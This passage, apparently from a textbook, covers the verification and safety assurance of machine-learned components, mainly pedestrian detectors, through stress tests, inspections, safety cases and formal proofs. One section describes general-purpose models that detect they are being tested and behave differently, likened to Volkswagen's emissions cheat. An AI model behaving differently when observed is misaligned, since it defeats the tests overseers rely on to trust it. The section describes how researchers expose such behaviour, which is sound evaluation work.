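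Both detectors classify every held-out photograph correctly. When a person steps into the road away from a crossing, the first calculates 0.9 and reports a pedestrian, while the second calculates 0.1 and reports nothing. The second also reports a pedestrian on every empty zebra crossing. The two training runs differed only in their starting weights, which developers normally set with a random number generator.

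D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in real training processes for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, the number that sets the sequence of random values. They checked that the models had equivalent held-out scores, then gave them stress tests, which probe particular kinds of behaviour that the ordinary test leaves open. They used three kinds of stress test, which for the town car could look like this:

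- A stratified test compares the miss rates for different groups, such as adults and children.
- A shifted test measures the average miss rate on data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as photographs from another camera.
- A contrastive test works like metamorphic testing, for example by removing the zebra crossing under a pedestrian.

In all four fields, models with equivalent held-out scores behaved differently under stress, so those scores did not determine how the models would behave. Harder tests or different data alone could have explained an equal decline in every model, but not these differences between models. The experiments do not show that every underspecified model is dangerous, because the models may differ in ways that don't matter for a given use.

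A new training run can therefore change how the town car's detector behaves, even if the data, the code and the 6.2 percent stay the same. The engineers need to repeat both the component test and the stress tests after each run. If several detectors have equal scores, they could also choose the one that does best under stress, provided they then measure it on fresh data. D'Amour and colleagues suggest adding constraints to training so that it favours models with the required behaviour, and their results indicate that this need not lower the held-out score. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) explores this idea for prostate cancer by bringing clinicians' experience into the model.

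A contrastive test for zebra crossings detects only a reliance on zebra crossings. The National Academies therefore also recommend tools that show which parts of an image led to the output, but say that both the tools and the design of test data need to improve. Such reliance arises during training, at the tip of the V, though the coincidences that allow it come from the data.

### A component score that does not track the hazard

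Suppose a better detector misses only 1 percent of single images, and the car receives ten images of each pedestrian before it has to brake. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing a pedestrian in all ten is

0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

If the misses coincide, the detector has a 1 percent chance of missing all ten images of a person and otherwise misses none, so the car would overlook one pedestrian in a hundred. A car whose detector missed images independently would practically never overlook a pedestrian, even though both detectors have the same component score.

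An example from aviation shows how much depends on this when engineers derive a component requirement from a safety target. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, considers a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The system may overlook a sign with a probability of at most 0.0002. A learned detector examines 12 images during the approach, and conventional software confirms the sign if the detector finds it in at least six. The system therefore fails if the detector misses the sign in seven images or more. If p is the miss rate for single images and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is

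Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result reaches the target of 0.0002 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement slightly lower, at 0.1, for which the formula gives about 0.00005.

If all 12 results coincide, however, the probability of failure is 0.1, or 500 times the target. Even a little clustering is enough to miss the target. Suppose one sign in a hundred is so faded that the detector misses it in every image, while its misses on the other signs are independent. The overall miss rate for single images can still be 10 percent, but the system overlooks at least 1 percent of signs, which is 50 times the target. The system can meet its target only if no more than one sign in 5,000 is that faded.

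Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent. He defends assuming independence to set the requirement, but states that engineers must use realistic, correlated images to verify that the component meets it. This defence holds if they also verify the 0.0002 target directly, on complete approaches to signs. If they checked only the 10 percent figure, the detector that can't recognize faded signs would pass.

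The two checks need different data. Pai calculates that 26,393 independent images are enough to estimate the detector's error rate to within 1.2 percentage points, with at most a 0.1 percent chance of a larger error. By the no-failure formula, showing with 95 percent confidence that the system meets its target takes about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure, each supplying 12 images. Pai's calculation leaves out false detections, and he says this omission makes the current requirements more optimistic than they should be.

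The rest of the system can also turn tolerable component errors into a hazard. In Tempe, the sensors had detected an object for several seconds, so a score that counted only detections would have rated the sensing as a success. The danger came partly from how the path-prediction software handled each change of classification. Schleiß and colleagues address the way component errors lead to system hazards by dividing the acceptable risk into targets for each learned component in the chain from sensor to decision. Such faults arise halfway down the left side of the V, where engineers divide a system requirement among components.

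### Assumptions about inputs nobody has seen

The faults described so far all concern situations that engineers could in principle have listed. But new kinds of objects can appear on the town's streets after the car goes on sale, even within the car's operating domain. The National Academies call such settings open worlds. They recommend that each learned component have a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is too unfamiliar for the component to process reliably.

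A novelty detector compares the component's internal representation of a new object with its representations of known ones. But a network learns to represent only the features it needs for its training task. If an unfamiliar object differs from known ones in a feature that never varied in the training data, the network may represent it as something familiar, and the detector will then fail to flag it.

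Engineers can test a novelty detector by keeping some kinds of objects out of training. For the town car, they might hold back all images of horse riders, delivery robots and people in carnival costumes. If the detector raises an alarm for 190 of 200 such images, its measured success rate is 95 percent. The engineers can apply this figure to future novelties only if they assume that those will resemble the ones they held back. They can't check this by sampling future novelties, because once they have collected images of a new kind of object, it is no longer unknown to them, and they will usually want to train on it.

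This is the problem behind Finding 3-7 of the National Academies' report, which states that the validity of learned components depends on assumptions that engineers cannot check before deployment. In particular, they must assume that the training data vary in all the important ways that unfamiliar inputs will. The finding also applies to detectors that check whether the car is still inside its operating domain. These are easier to test because independent teams can specify and collect examples from outside the domain, but those examples may still be unrepresentative.

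Tests with held-back objects are useful despite the finding. If the detector raised an alarm for only 40 of the 200 images, the engineers would know before deployment that it was poor. A good result is weaker evidence because it depends on the choice of objects.

A system that recognises an object as unknown must still respond to it safely. Uber's system had a category for unknown objects, but it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. The Tempe crash shows what can follow from a poor response to uncertainty, although it was not a failure of novelty detection, since a pedestrian with a bicycle is hardly a novelty. Engineers make the assumption about future inputs on the left side of the V, when they describe the operating domain and the data, but they get direct evidence about it only after deployment, from monitors in the car and the novelties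 those monitors record.

### Models that can recognise a test

Tests of general-purpose models, such as those that write text and program code, can also miss faults because the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in real use. Test questions often have a tidy format, an invented company or an unusually convenient opportunity to break a rule, and a model trained on a great deal of text can recognize these clues.

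Programmers have deliberately made conventional software behave differently during tests. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and to use their full emission controls only then. A general-purpose model can learn this behaviour without being programmed to if its training has rewarded good behaviour in situations that look like tests.

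Researchers can measure the ability by asking a model to sort a mixture of test conversations and real ones. A high score shows only that the model can tell them apart. To find out whether this affects its behaviour, researchers have to compare how it acts in the same task with and without the clues that it is being tested. The town car's detector is a much simpler case, because it has one narrow task and processes images without any account of why it receives them. It could still react differently to the dummies on a proving ground, but that would be an ordinary shortcut. The ability arises in training, at the tip of the V, and can weaken the evidence from every test on the right side.

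### Methods that can expose each fault

| Fault | Where it arises on the V | Methods able to expose it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong requirement | Operating domain and system requirements, upper left | Hazard analysis, reviews with users, trials of the complete car | Reviewers may overlook the same situation, and trials may not encounter it |
| Gap shared by training and test data | Data description and collection, just above the tip | Review of the data against the operating domain, independently collected data, trials in use | Engineers can search only for features they have thought of |
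| Shortcut learning or underspecification | Training, at the tip, often because of coincidences in the data | Stress tests on several trained models, altered backgrounds, tools that show which parts of an image matter | Each stress test covers only the behaviour it was designed for |
| Component score that does not track the hazard | Division of system requirements among components, halfway down the left | Analysis of how errors combine, tests on complete encounters, simulation, system tests | Showing a very low failure rate takes many independent encounters |
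| Wrong assumption about novel inputs | Operating domain and data description, on the left | Held-back objects before deployment, monitoring in use | Direct evidence comes only after deployment |
| Model that recognises tests | Training, at the tip | Comparison of behaviour with and without clues, tests built from real tasks, monitoring in use | Testers may not know which clues the model uses |

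## Reviewing requirements, hazards and data

A colleague who compares the recording log with the description of the operating domain can notice before training that the photographs from the town car's summer recording drives include no low sun. A test on photographs from those drives can't reveal this gap. Reviewers can look for many other faults in documents and data in the same way.

### How a formal inspection works

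If a colleague skims a document and sends a few comments, nobody knows how thorough the review was. A Fagan inspection, named after the IBM engineer Michael Fagan, who described it in 1976, fixes who reads what and what happens to each finding. Borg and colleagues held two of them for SMIRK, one on the requirements specification and one on the data specification. Each had six steps:

1. Planning: the authors prepare the document and invite the reviewers.
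2. Overview: the authors explain how the document is organised and introduce a checklist. Each reviewer gets a perspective that suits their expertise. For the town car, one reviewer might read the data specification as a labeller who has to apply it, and another as a brake engineer.
3. Preparation: each reviewer reads the document alone and notes questions and problems.
4. Meeting: authors and reviewers go through the whole document, compare their findings and record every issue. For SMIRK, this took place two weeks after the individual reading began.
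5. Rework: the authors correct the document and keep a record of each change.
6. Follow-up: the reviewers who raised the issues check that the corrections resolve them.

Because the reviewers first read alone, their lists also allow an estimate of how many faults everyone missed. The SMIRK team used capture-recapture for this, a technique that biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose two reviewers read the town car's data specification. The first finds 12 faults, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The first reviewer has found 6 of the second reviewer's 10, which suggests that she finds about 60 percent of all faults. If her 12 faults are 60 percent of the total, there are about 20:

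total ≈ (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

Together the reviewers have found 16 faults, so about 4 remain. The estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. If some faults are obvious, both reviewers find them, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

The inspection of SMIRK's requirements added two new ones. The detector must identify pedestrians regardless of their size in the image, and regardless of their appearance. An existing requirement, to perform as required in every situation within the operating domain, arguably covered both, but it is hard to check. A requirement about size can be checked on particular images, such as those of children and distant adults.

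### What reviewers can read in a learned component

Most of what goes into a learned component is readable. The table gives examples for the town car.

| Item | What the reviewer asks | A fault that reading can find |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Could two people understand this differently? | "Within 50 metres" does not say whether the distance starts at the camera or the bumper |
| Operating domain | Does every condition have a limit? | "Street lighting" has no minimum brightness |
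| Data specification | Does every condition have examples? | It covers rain, but not the wet, reflective road after rain |
| Labelling rules | Would two people draw the same rectangle? | There is no rule for a pedestrian whose umbrella hides her head |
| Labels | Is this rectangle correct? | It surrounds a shop-window mannequin |
| Training plan | Does it fix decisions before the results are known? | Developers may set the confidence threshold using the test photographs |
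| Training code | Does it do what the plan describes? | It mirrors some images to create more examples, but leaves their rectangles where they were |

Training code is conventional software, so a programmer can review it line by line. This is worthwhile because a mistake such as the unmirrored rectangles may cause no error message, and the program would then train on wrong answers.

Reading the weights finds much less. SMIRK's detector has about 7.5 million of them. Reading one per second without a break would take almost three months and reveal very little, because no weight is right or wrong by itself. Its effect depends on the other weights and on the image. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) point out in *Safely Entering the Deep* that some networks have hundreds of millions of weights, as part of explaining why source-code review does not carry over to them.

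Some learned models are easier to read than others. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, give the example of a weather model built from named variables such as temperature and type of precipitation. A reviewer could spot bad logic in an equally readable pedestrian detector, even without a specification, because everyone is an expert at recognising pedestrians. Salay and Czarnecki propose that developers use the most readable type of model that can do the job and justify any less readable choice.

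They also propose that engineers decide before development starts which safety requirements can be specified completely, and have those programmed. Detecting any obstacle within 10 metres can be specified completely, given suitable sensors, but recognising a pedestrian cannot. For some purposes the obstacle detector is enough, since every pedestrian is also an obstacle. It could not replace the pedestrian detector in the town car, because braking hard for every empty cardboard box would violate the ban on unnecessary emergency braking.

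### Which ISO 26262 methods carry over

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how often the situation arises, how well the driver can control it and how severe the harm would be. These ratings determine a level from A to D, with D the strictest, and the standard recommends some software methods more strongly at the higher levels.

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, counted 75 software techniques in the standard, 34 of them for individual components. They judged that about 40 percent of these 34 could not be used on a learned component. One example is the rule against using the same variable name for several purposes, which has no counterpart in a neural network. The rest could be used either directly or after adaptation. Testing with boundary values needs no change, because the tester doesn't need to know how the component works inside. A walk-through,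 in which colleagues follow a program step by step, would need adapting.

The 2018 report by Salay and Czarnecki lists 83 methods and separately examines two obstacles, the lack of a complete specification and an implementation that people can't read. They calculated what share of the methods remains usable, counting highly recommended methods twice and recommended ones once, and averaged the results over the four levels. They use "verification" here to mean checks other than tests, such as inspections and code analysis.

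| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, readable implementation | 50% | 52% |
| Specification available, unreadable implementation | 26% | 97% |

A pedestrian-detection network faces both obstacles, and either one can rule out a method. By this weighting, at most 26 percent of the verification methods and 52 percent of the testing methods remain usable. These shares rest on the researchers' judgement of each method, and they measure how much of the standard applies, not how many faults would go unnoticed.

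Salay and Czarnecki would close part of the gap by replacing the complete specification with two documents that reviewers can read. The first contains requirements for the data sets, and the second is the strongest partial specification that anyone can write. It might include the rule that an object more than 8 feet tall is not a pedestrian, or that adding snow to an image must not change the answer. They also read the standard as requiring engineers to assess every failure on the test set individually. For the town car, engineers would have to examine each of the 186 missed pedestrians as well as the 6.2 percent miss rate.

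Both assessments concern the 2011 edition of ISO 26262. The second edition, published in December 2018, added trucks, buses and motorcycles, so the counts may not hold exactly for it. Other standards cover problems that ISO 26262 leaves out. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, as hazards from a detector usually do. A detector can miss a person in a dark coat even when nothing is broken. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles.

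### From an unsafe braking action to a data requirement

A hazard analysis starts from possible harm and works back to its causes. At a workshop for SMIRK, representatives of all the participating organisations identified two hazards, a missed pedestrian and "ghost braking" for something that is not a pedestrian. They rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can still brake. This rating needs its own review because, as Salay and colleagues warn, drivers may become complacent if they think an assistance system is smarter than it is, even when nothing has malfunctioned. A driver who has stopped watching the road, like the operator in Tempe, is a much weaker safeguard than the rating implies.

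System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method developed by Nancy Leveson, gives analysts a more detailed starting point. They take a control action and consider four ways in which it can be unsafe. For "apply full braking", these are:

- The car doesn't brake although it is about to hit a pedestrian.
- The car brakes although there is no danger of hitting anyone.
- The car brakes too early or too late.
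- The car releases the brakes too soon or keeps them on too long.

The first two correspond to SMIRK's hazards. The third leads to a fault in the data. The fourth includes the early brake release that the town car's engineers found by running the braking rule as a program.

Suppose a woman steps out from behind a parked van when the car is 28 metres away, travelling at 50 km/h on a wet road. The vehicle requirement doesn't cover this case, but the car can still stop with more than 4 metres to spare. The woman is half a metre wide and walks at 1.2 metres a second, so she takes about 0.4 seconds to come fully into view. If the detector recognises only people who are completely visible, the car travels almost 6 metres further before it begins to react, and it reaches her at more than 10 km/h.

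The engineers now look for the reason the detector would wait. They find few partly hidden pedestrians in the training data, and a rule that labellers skip anyone who is less than half visible. The rule does more harm than the shortage. An unlabelled person counts as background in training, so the loss rises whenever the detector correctly reports a woman mostly hidden by a van. Training therefore adjusts the weights to make such detections less likely. The component test can't expose this, because the labellers followed the same rule for the test photographs.

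The analysis ends in a new data requirement, with illustrative figures:

For each combination of light and weather in the operating domain, the training data and the verification data shall each contain at least 500 labelled pedestrians who are between 25 and 50 percent visible.

The engineers also have to change the labelling rule, relabel the existing photographs and report a separate miss rate for partly hidden people. They should also track false detections, since a detector that classifies a sleeve and a shoulder as a person may do the same with a coat on a market stall.

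Analysts also often use failure mode and effects analysis, which lists the ways each part can fail and what follows. For a learned component the list is short. Salay and colleagues argue that faults in the training set, the learning algorithm or the network's structure all show up as one kind of failure, an incorrect output for some input. It is then more useful to ask in which circumstances the output is wrong and how common those circumstances are. *Toward a Methodology for the Verification and Validation of AI-Based Systems* (Paardekooper and Borth, 2024) addresses this question by combining such an analysis with a probabilistic model of the operating domain. The methodology is only an outline and still needs further research.

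### Coverage and independence of the data

Ashmore and colleagues proposed four properties for judging a data set. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) illustrates each with an example. Data are relevant if they match the conditions of use, for instance by coming from the same model of camera. They are accurate if the labels are right, which for images of skin lesions might mean having at least three experts check each one. A balanced data set for weather forecasting has about the same number of samples from each month. A complete data set for an outdoor security camera includes images from both day and night.

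To check completeness, reviewers compare the data with the requirements. They can do this for a real system, SMIRK, because its documents are published. Its data requirements cover all pedestrian speeds from standing still to 15 km/h, but the image-generation log lists only 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres a second. The log therefore includes no stationary pedestrians and none faster than 14.4 km/h.

The second difference is trivial, but the first could matter. Borg and colleagues state that SMIRK must brake for a stationary pedestrian on the road, and that some detection systems are known to have difficulty with this. A standing figure may look different from a walking one, even in a single image. The team's tests of the complete system include stationary pedestrians and could still reveal a weakness, but a reader who compares the two lists can raise the concern before training.

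Independence between data sets is easy to lose when the images come from video. Suppose developers randomly assign 80 percent of the images to training and keep the rest for checking. At ten images a second, each image has near copies a tenth of a second before and after it. The chance that neither copy is in the training set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. The other 96 percent of the held-back images would test little more than whether the detector can recognize scenes from its training data. Borg and colleagues avoided this by keeping all images from each video sequence together when they divided their development data.

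Engineers from one company led the development of the model, and engineers from another, who had taken no part in it, led the verification. This separation protects against a developer tuning the model to the final test, deliberately or not, but not against a gap in the simulator that supplied all the images.

### Auditing the labels

A wrong label can make a detector look worse or better than it is. Suppose labellers overlooked 60 pedestrians in the photographs for the component test, most of them in dark clothing at night. The detector has trouble with the same people and misses 45 of the 60. The test counted 186 misses among 3,000 labelled pedestrians, or 6.2 percent. The true figure for these photographs is

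(186 + 45) / (3000 + 60) ≈ 7.5%

which is above the permitted 7 percent. The test set gave a flattering result because the labellers and the detector failed on the same people.

Label errors can also change which of two detectors appears better. Suppose 60 of another 3,000 rectangles surround mannequins, and the labellers made the same mistake in the training data. Detector A ignores all the mannequins, while detector B reports them all as people.

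| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Real pedestrians missed, out of 2,940 | 126 (4.3%) | 150 (5.1%) |
| Mannequins counted as misses, out of 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Measured miss rate | 6.2% | 5.0% |

A team that relied on the measured rate would choose B, which misses more people and may also brake for shop windows.

Checking only the cases in which the detector disagrees with the labels is quick, but it gives a biased correction. Engineers who look through the misses and delete the wrong rectangles can only lower the miss rate, and they never see the people whom both the labellers and the detector overlooked. In a less biased audit, someone relabels a random sample of whole images without seeing the first labels. If the auditors check 300 rectangles this way and find 9 wrong, the measured error rate is 3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.6 to 5.6 percent. Capture-recapture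 can also use two independent sets of labels to estimate how many pedestrians both labellers missed.

Labels calculated by a program need checking too. To score SMIRK's detector, the team divided the overlap between the predicted and correct rectangles by the total area they cover, and required at least 0.5. In one image the result was only 0.3, so the detection counted as a false report even though the detector had found the pedestrian. The team suspected that a single pixel of the person below the visible arm had made the "correct" rectangle much larger. Braking would have been the right response if that pedestrian had been on a collision course, so something that didn't matter to safety had lowered the detector's score.

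### AMLAS and the SMIRK safety case

Reviews are more useful if someone can later see what the reviewers checked and concluded. A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, provides a process for building this argument for a learned component and patterns for structuring it. The process has six stages, which produce or use 34 items of evidence. Each stage ends with its own part of the argument, and a problem at any stage can require developers to return to an earlier one.

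The table shows what Borg and colleagues recorded for SMIRK at each stage.

| AMLAS stage | Task | Examples from SMIRK's record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which safety requirements the learned component has to meet | System description, operating domain, the two braking hazards |
| 2. Requirements | Turn them into requirements that developers can use, and validate these | Six performance and four robustness requirements, results of the first inspection |
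| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check the data | Twenty data requirements, results of the second inspection, three separate data sets |
| 4. Learning | Train the model and test it internally | Training settings, and the reason for a confidence threshold of 0.448 |
| 5. Verification | Test the model on data that had no influence on training | Results for the whole set and for eight groups, such as children and partly hidden pedestrians |
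| 6. Deployment | Integrate the model and test the system | 38 scenarios in the simulator, and a log of erroneous behaviour |

An assessor can trace a single hazard, such as a missed pedestrian, through this record. That hazard leads to a requirement to identify pedestrians of any size. A matrix links this requirement to data requirements, including one for distances from 10 to 100 metres. The generation log lists ten starting distances in that range, and the test results separate pedestrians nearer than 50 metres from those further away. If a link is missing, as it appears to be for standing pedestrians, the assessor knows which document to check.

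The record is large for such a restricted system. Borg and colleagues believe theirs was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its developers. Their work is good evidence that others can apply the method, but a single demonstration in a simulator can't show that it makes products safer.

According to Imrie and colleagues, AMLAS assumes that the safety requirements allocated to the component are correct and leaves the evidence for this to the safety case for the whole system. A team could therefore complete all six stages for the town car's detector without noticing that the vehicle requirement sets no maximum impact speed. Imrie and colleagues also adapt AMLAS to components that learn by trial and error. These don't learn from a fixed set of examples, so developers produce and review plans for training, internal testing and verification instead of the three data sets.

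ISO/PAS 8800 brings similar ideas into the car industry's standards. It describes a life cycle for data sets that runs from requirements and design through collection, verification and validation to maintenance. The town car's data set needs maintenance because the streets will change. If electric scooters become common two years after the recording drives, the data will no longer match the operating domain, even though every label is still correct.

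### Reviewers with the same blind spot

Reviewers can find only the problems that at least one of them can notice. Everyone who inspected SMIRK's documents worked in automotive research and development. They could bring different expertise, but none of them read the requirements as, for example, a wheelchair user. SMIRK's requirements cover only upright pedestrians, not people sitting or lying on the road. The team stated this exclusion openly, and it suits a demonstrator in a simulator. The same exclusion in the town car's requirements would leave out wheelchair users and anyone who has fallen on a crossing.

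The National Academies suggest having several teams write the requirements independently, and regard good agreement as an important sign that the requirements are valid. Suppose two teams each list the situations the town car must handle. The first lists 40 and the second 36, with 30 in common. Capture-recapture gives an estimated total of 40 × 36 / 30, or 48. The teams have found 46 between them, so only about two seem to be missing.

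But if both teams consist of engineers who drive to work, neither may think of a child who crawls under a parked car to fetch a ball. Situations that neither team could have thought of don't affect the overlap, so the estimate stays at two no matter how many there are. Agreement is stronger evidence when the teams differ in experience, for example when one includes a bus driver, a school crossing guard and a wheelchair user. Such teams will probably agree less at first. In the example, 16 situations appear on only one list, and the engineers have to decide for each whether the other team left it out for a reason or overlooked it.

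## Mathematical analysis of the trained model

Reviewers learn almost nothing from reading the weights of the town car's detector one at a time, but a program can calculate with all of them together. Once the developers have frozen the weights, the detector is a mathematical function f, and it is possible to prove statements about it. Engineers describe a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and a program tries to show that

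f(x) is in Y for every x in X

Formal verification proves a statement about a neural network for every input in a defined range, whereas a test checks it only at chosen points. Suppose engineers want to know whether a detector still finds a pedestrian when camera noise shifts each colour value by at most one step. Even a tiny image of 52 by 52 pixels has 8,112 colour values, and each can go down by one, stay the same or go up by one. That makes 3⁸¹¹² possible images, a number with almost 3,900 digits. Engineers can test a few million of these images, while a proof covers all of them.

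### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which can each take any value from 0 to 1. It has two units, h₁ and h₂, and one output y:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

The claim to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5. A test with x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3 gives h₁ = 0.5, h₂ = 0 and y = 0.5, which is consistent with the claim but does not show whether it holds for other inputs.

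The simplest proof method carries ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Since both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The same holds for h₂. Adding the two ranges puts y between 0 and 2. These interval bounds are correct, but 2 is more than 1.5, so they don't prove the claim.

The calculation allowed h₁ and h₂ to be 1 at the same time, which can never happen. Splitting the problem into two cases avoids this:

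- If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.
- If x₁ is below x₂, then h₁ = 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1.

Every input belongs to one of the cases, so y is never more than 1, and the claim is proved.

There is also a way to prove it without splitting. For any z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is at most (z + 1)/2, a straight line that meets the function at both ends of the range. Using this line for both units gives

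y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel because the lines include how each unit depends on them, while the intervals do not. However, the line leaves a gap in the middle, where it gives 0.5 at z = 0 although the true value is 0. Over many layers, such gaps can add up until the bounds are too loose to prove anything.

### Sound and complete methods

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft technical specification on the verification and validation of AI systems, defines a verification method as sound if every property it reports as holding does hold. A method is complete if it reports every property that holds.

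Interval bounds are sound because they never prove a false claim, but they are incomplete because they can fail to prove a true one, as they did here. When they fail, the engineers don't know whether the network violates the claim or the bounds are too loose to prove it. The case split is sound and complete because the network is linear within each case, and a program can find the exact maximum of a linear function over such a region. If the claim had been that y is at most 0.9, the split would have produced the counterexample x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where y is 1.

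Complete methods take a lot of computation because each unit that can be either zero or positive doubles the number of cases. Ten such units give 1,024 cases, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the main limit on such methods. According to the ISO/IEC draft, verifying deep networks is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every network.

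In practice, programs avoid most of the cases by combining splits with bounds, a method called branch and bound. Bounds often show that a unit is always zero or always positive for the inputs in X, so the program doesn't need to split it. The program splits only where the bounds are too loose, calculates tighter bounds for each part, and drops a part as soon as its bounds prove the claim.

A program can also split the inputs. In the example, cutting the square of possible inputs into four smaller squares is enough, because interval bounds then give at most 1 on each. Halving the range of every input gives 4 boxes for two inputs and 32 for five, but 2⁸¹¹² for the tiny image. Splitting inputs therefore suits networks with few inputs, while tools for image networks usually split the units.

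### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

The best-known early proofs concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A prototype used 45 small neural networks. Each takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, and returns a score for each of five possible advisories, such as a left turn. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. One property to be proved is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. In this property, the input condition X is a range for each of the five inputs, and the output condition Y is a comparison between the scores.

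*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that could analyse these networks, which were ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. It processes the weighted sums first and postpones splitting the units. This often lets the program ignore many of the units, according to *DeepSafe* (2017), which used Reluplex to look for regions where a network's answer is stable.

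The networks have 300 units each, and the original proofs took from seconds to days, with some never finishing. Such proofs are now routine. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools solved all 186 combinations of network and property within the limit of 116 seconds each. One, PyRAT, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45. The tools proved 139 of the 186 claims and found counterexamples to the other 47. Because the inputs are physical quantities, each counterexample describes a particular encounter between two aircraft, so engineers can decide whether the advisory is dangerous.

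### The 2026 verification competition

The competition gives every tool the same tasks on rented computers of equal cost. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and an incorrect answer loses 150 points. The event has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the regular track. The 2026 edition had thirteen tools and 24 benchmarks with 3,373 tasks.

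The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 tasks, or 94 percent, proving 1,982 claims and refuting 1,182. That share depends on the mix of tasks. Almost a third came from one benchmark with very small networks that classify sentences, and the tool solved all of these tasks and 91 percent of the rest. The table shows its results on eight of the benchmarks.

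| Benchmark | Weights per network | Tasks | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 | 20 s |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 | 116 s |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 | 100 s |
| Traffic signs, two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 | 480 s |
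| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 | 100 s |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 | 100 s |
| VGGNet-16 photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 20 min on average |
| Remaining useful life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 | 6 min on average |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool solved every task for the largest network, though some of those tasks allowed changes to only a few pixels. It left more than a third of the tasks unsolved for vision transformers with about 70,000 weights. Transformers combine their inputs through multiplications and other curved functions, which are harder to bound tightly with straight lines. A larger set X also makes verification harder because it leaves more units undecided.

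These shares also do not show how many ordinary images a tool could handle, because the CIFAR-100 benchmark leaves out images on which a simple method already succeeds, and the transformer benchmark also leaves out those for which an attack easily finds a counterexample. Another set of results covers all 10,000 test images for each of several networks trained to make proofs easier. One network classified 83.5 percent of the images correctly. For 66.0 percent, α,β-CROWN proved that the answer stays correct when each colour value changes by up to 2 of its 255 steps. It reached no verdict on 6.6 percent within 1,000 seconds. A network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8 steps had an accuracy of 57.2 percent and a proven share of 35.5 percent. Developers who want provable stability may therefore have to accept more mistakes on unchanged images.

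### What a proof about a detector covers

Most proofs about image networks concern whether the answer stays the same when the image changes slightly. For a photograph x and a limit ε, X contains every image whose colour values each differ from the corresponding values in x by at most ε, and Y contains the outputs that give the same answer as for x. One benchmark applies this to a detector based on YOLO, the type of network used in SMIRK. The property to prove is that at least one rectangle still identifies the same object with enough confidence. The winning tool proved this for 66 of 72 tasks.

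That detector is much simpler than the one in the town car. Its designers replaced the main part of the network with a far smaller one and used images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property applies only to the network's raw output, so a proof doesn't cover the conventional code that drops surplus rectangles. The proof would still hold if a fault in that code deleted the only rectangle around a pedestrian.

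Suppose the town car's engineers nevertheless obtain such proofs for 2,300 of the 2,814 pedestrians whom the detector found in its component test. They then know that noise of up to one step can't make the detector miss any of these people in those photographs. But the camera's next image, taken a tenth of a second later, lies outside X. The car is now 1.4 metres closer, and a pixel at the edge of a dark coat may have changed from black to the grey of the road, a difference of perhaps a hundred steps.

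Researchers have tried to describe more realistic changes. In one benchmark, X contains the views of a room from a camera that moves or turns slightly. The best tools solved 99 of 100 tasks, but the movements were tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, which is far less than a car's camera shakes on any road.

A stability proof also doesn't show that the original answer was right. If the detector misses a woman in a dark coat, a tool might prove that it will still miss her under every change of one step. For any of the 186 pedestrians missed in the component test, a successful proof would show that the error persists under all such changes.

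### Why "detects every pedestrian" has no formula

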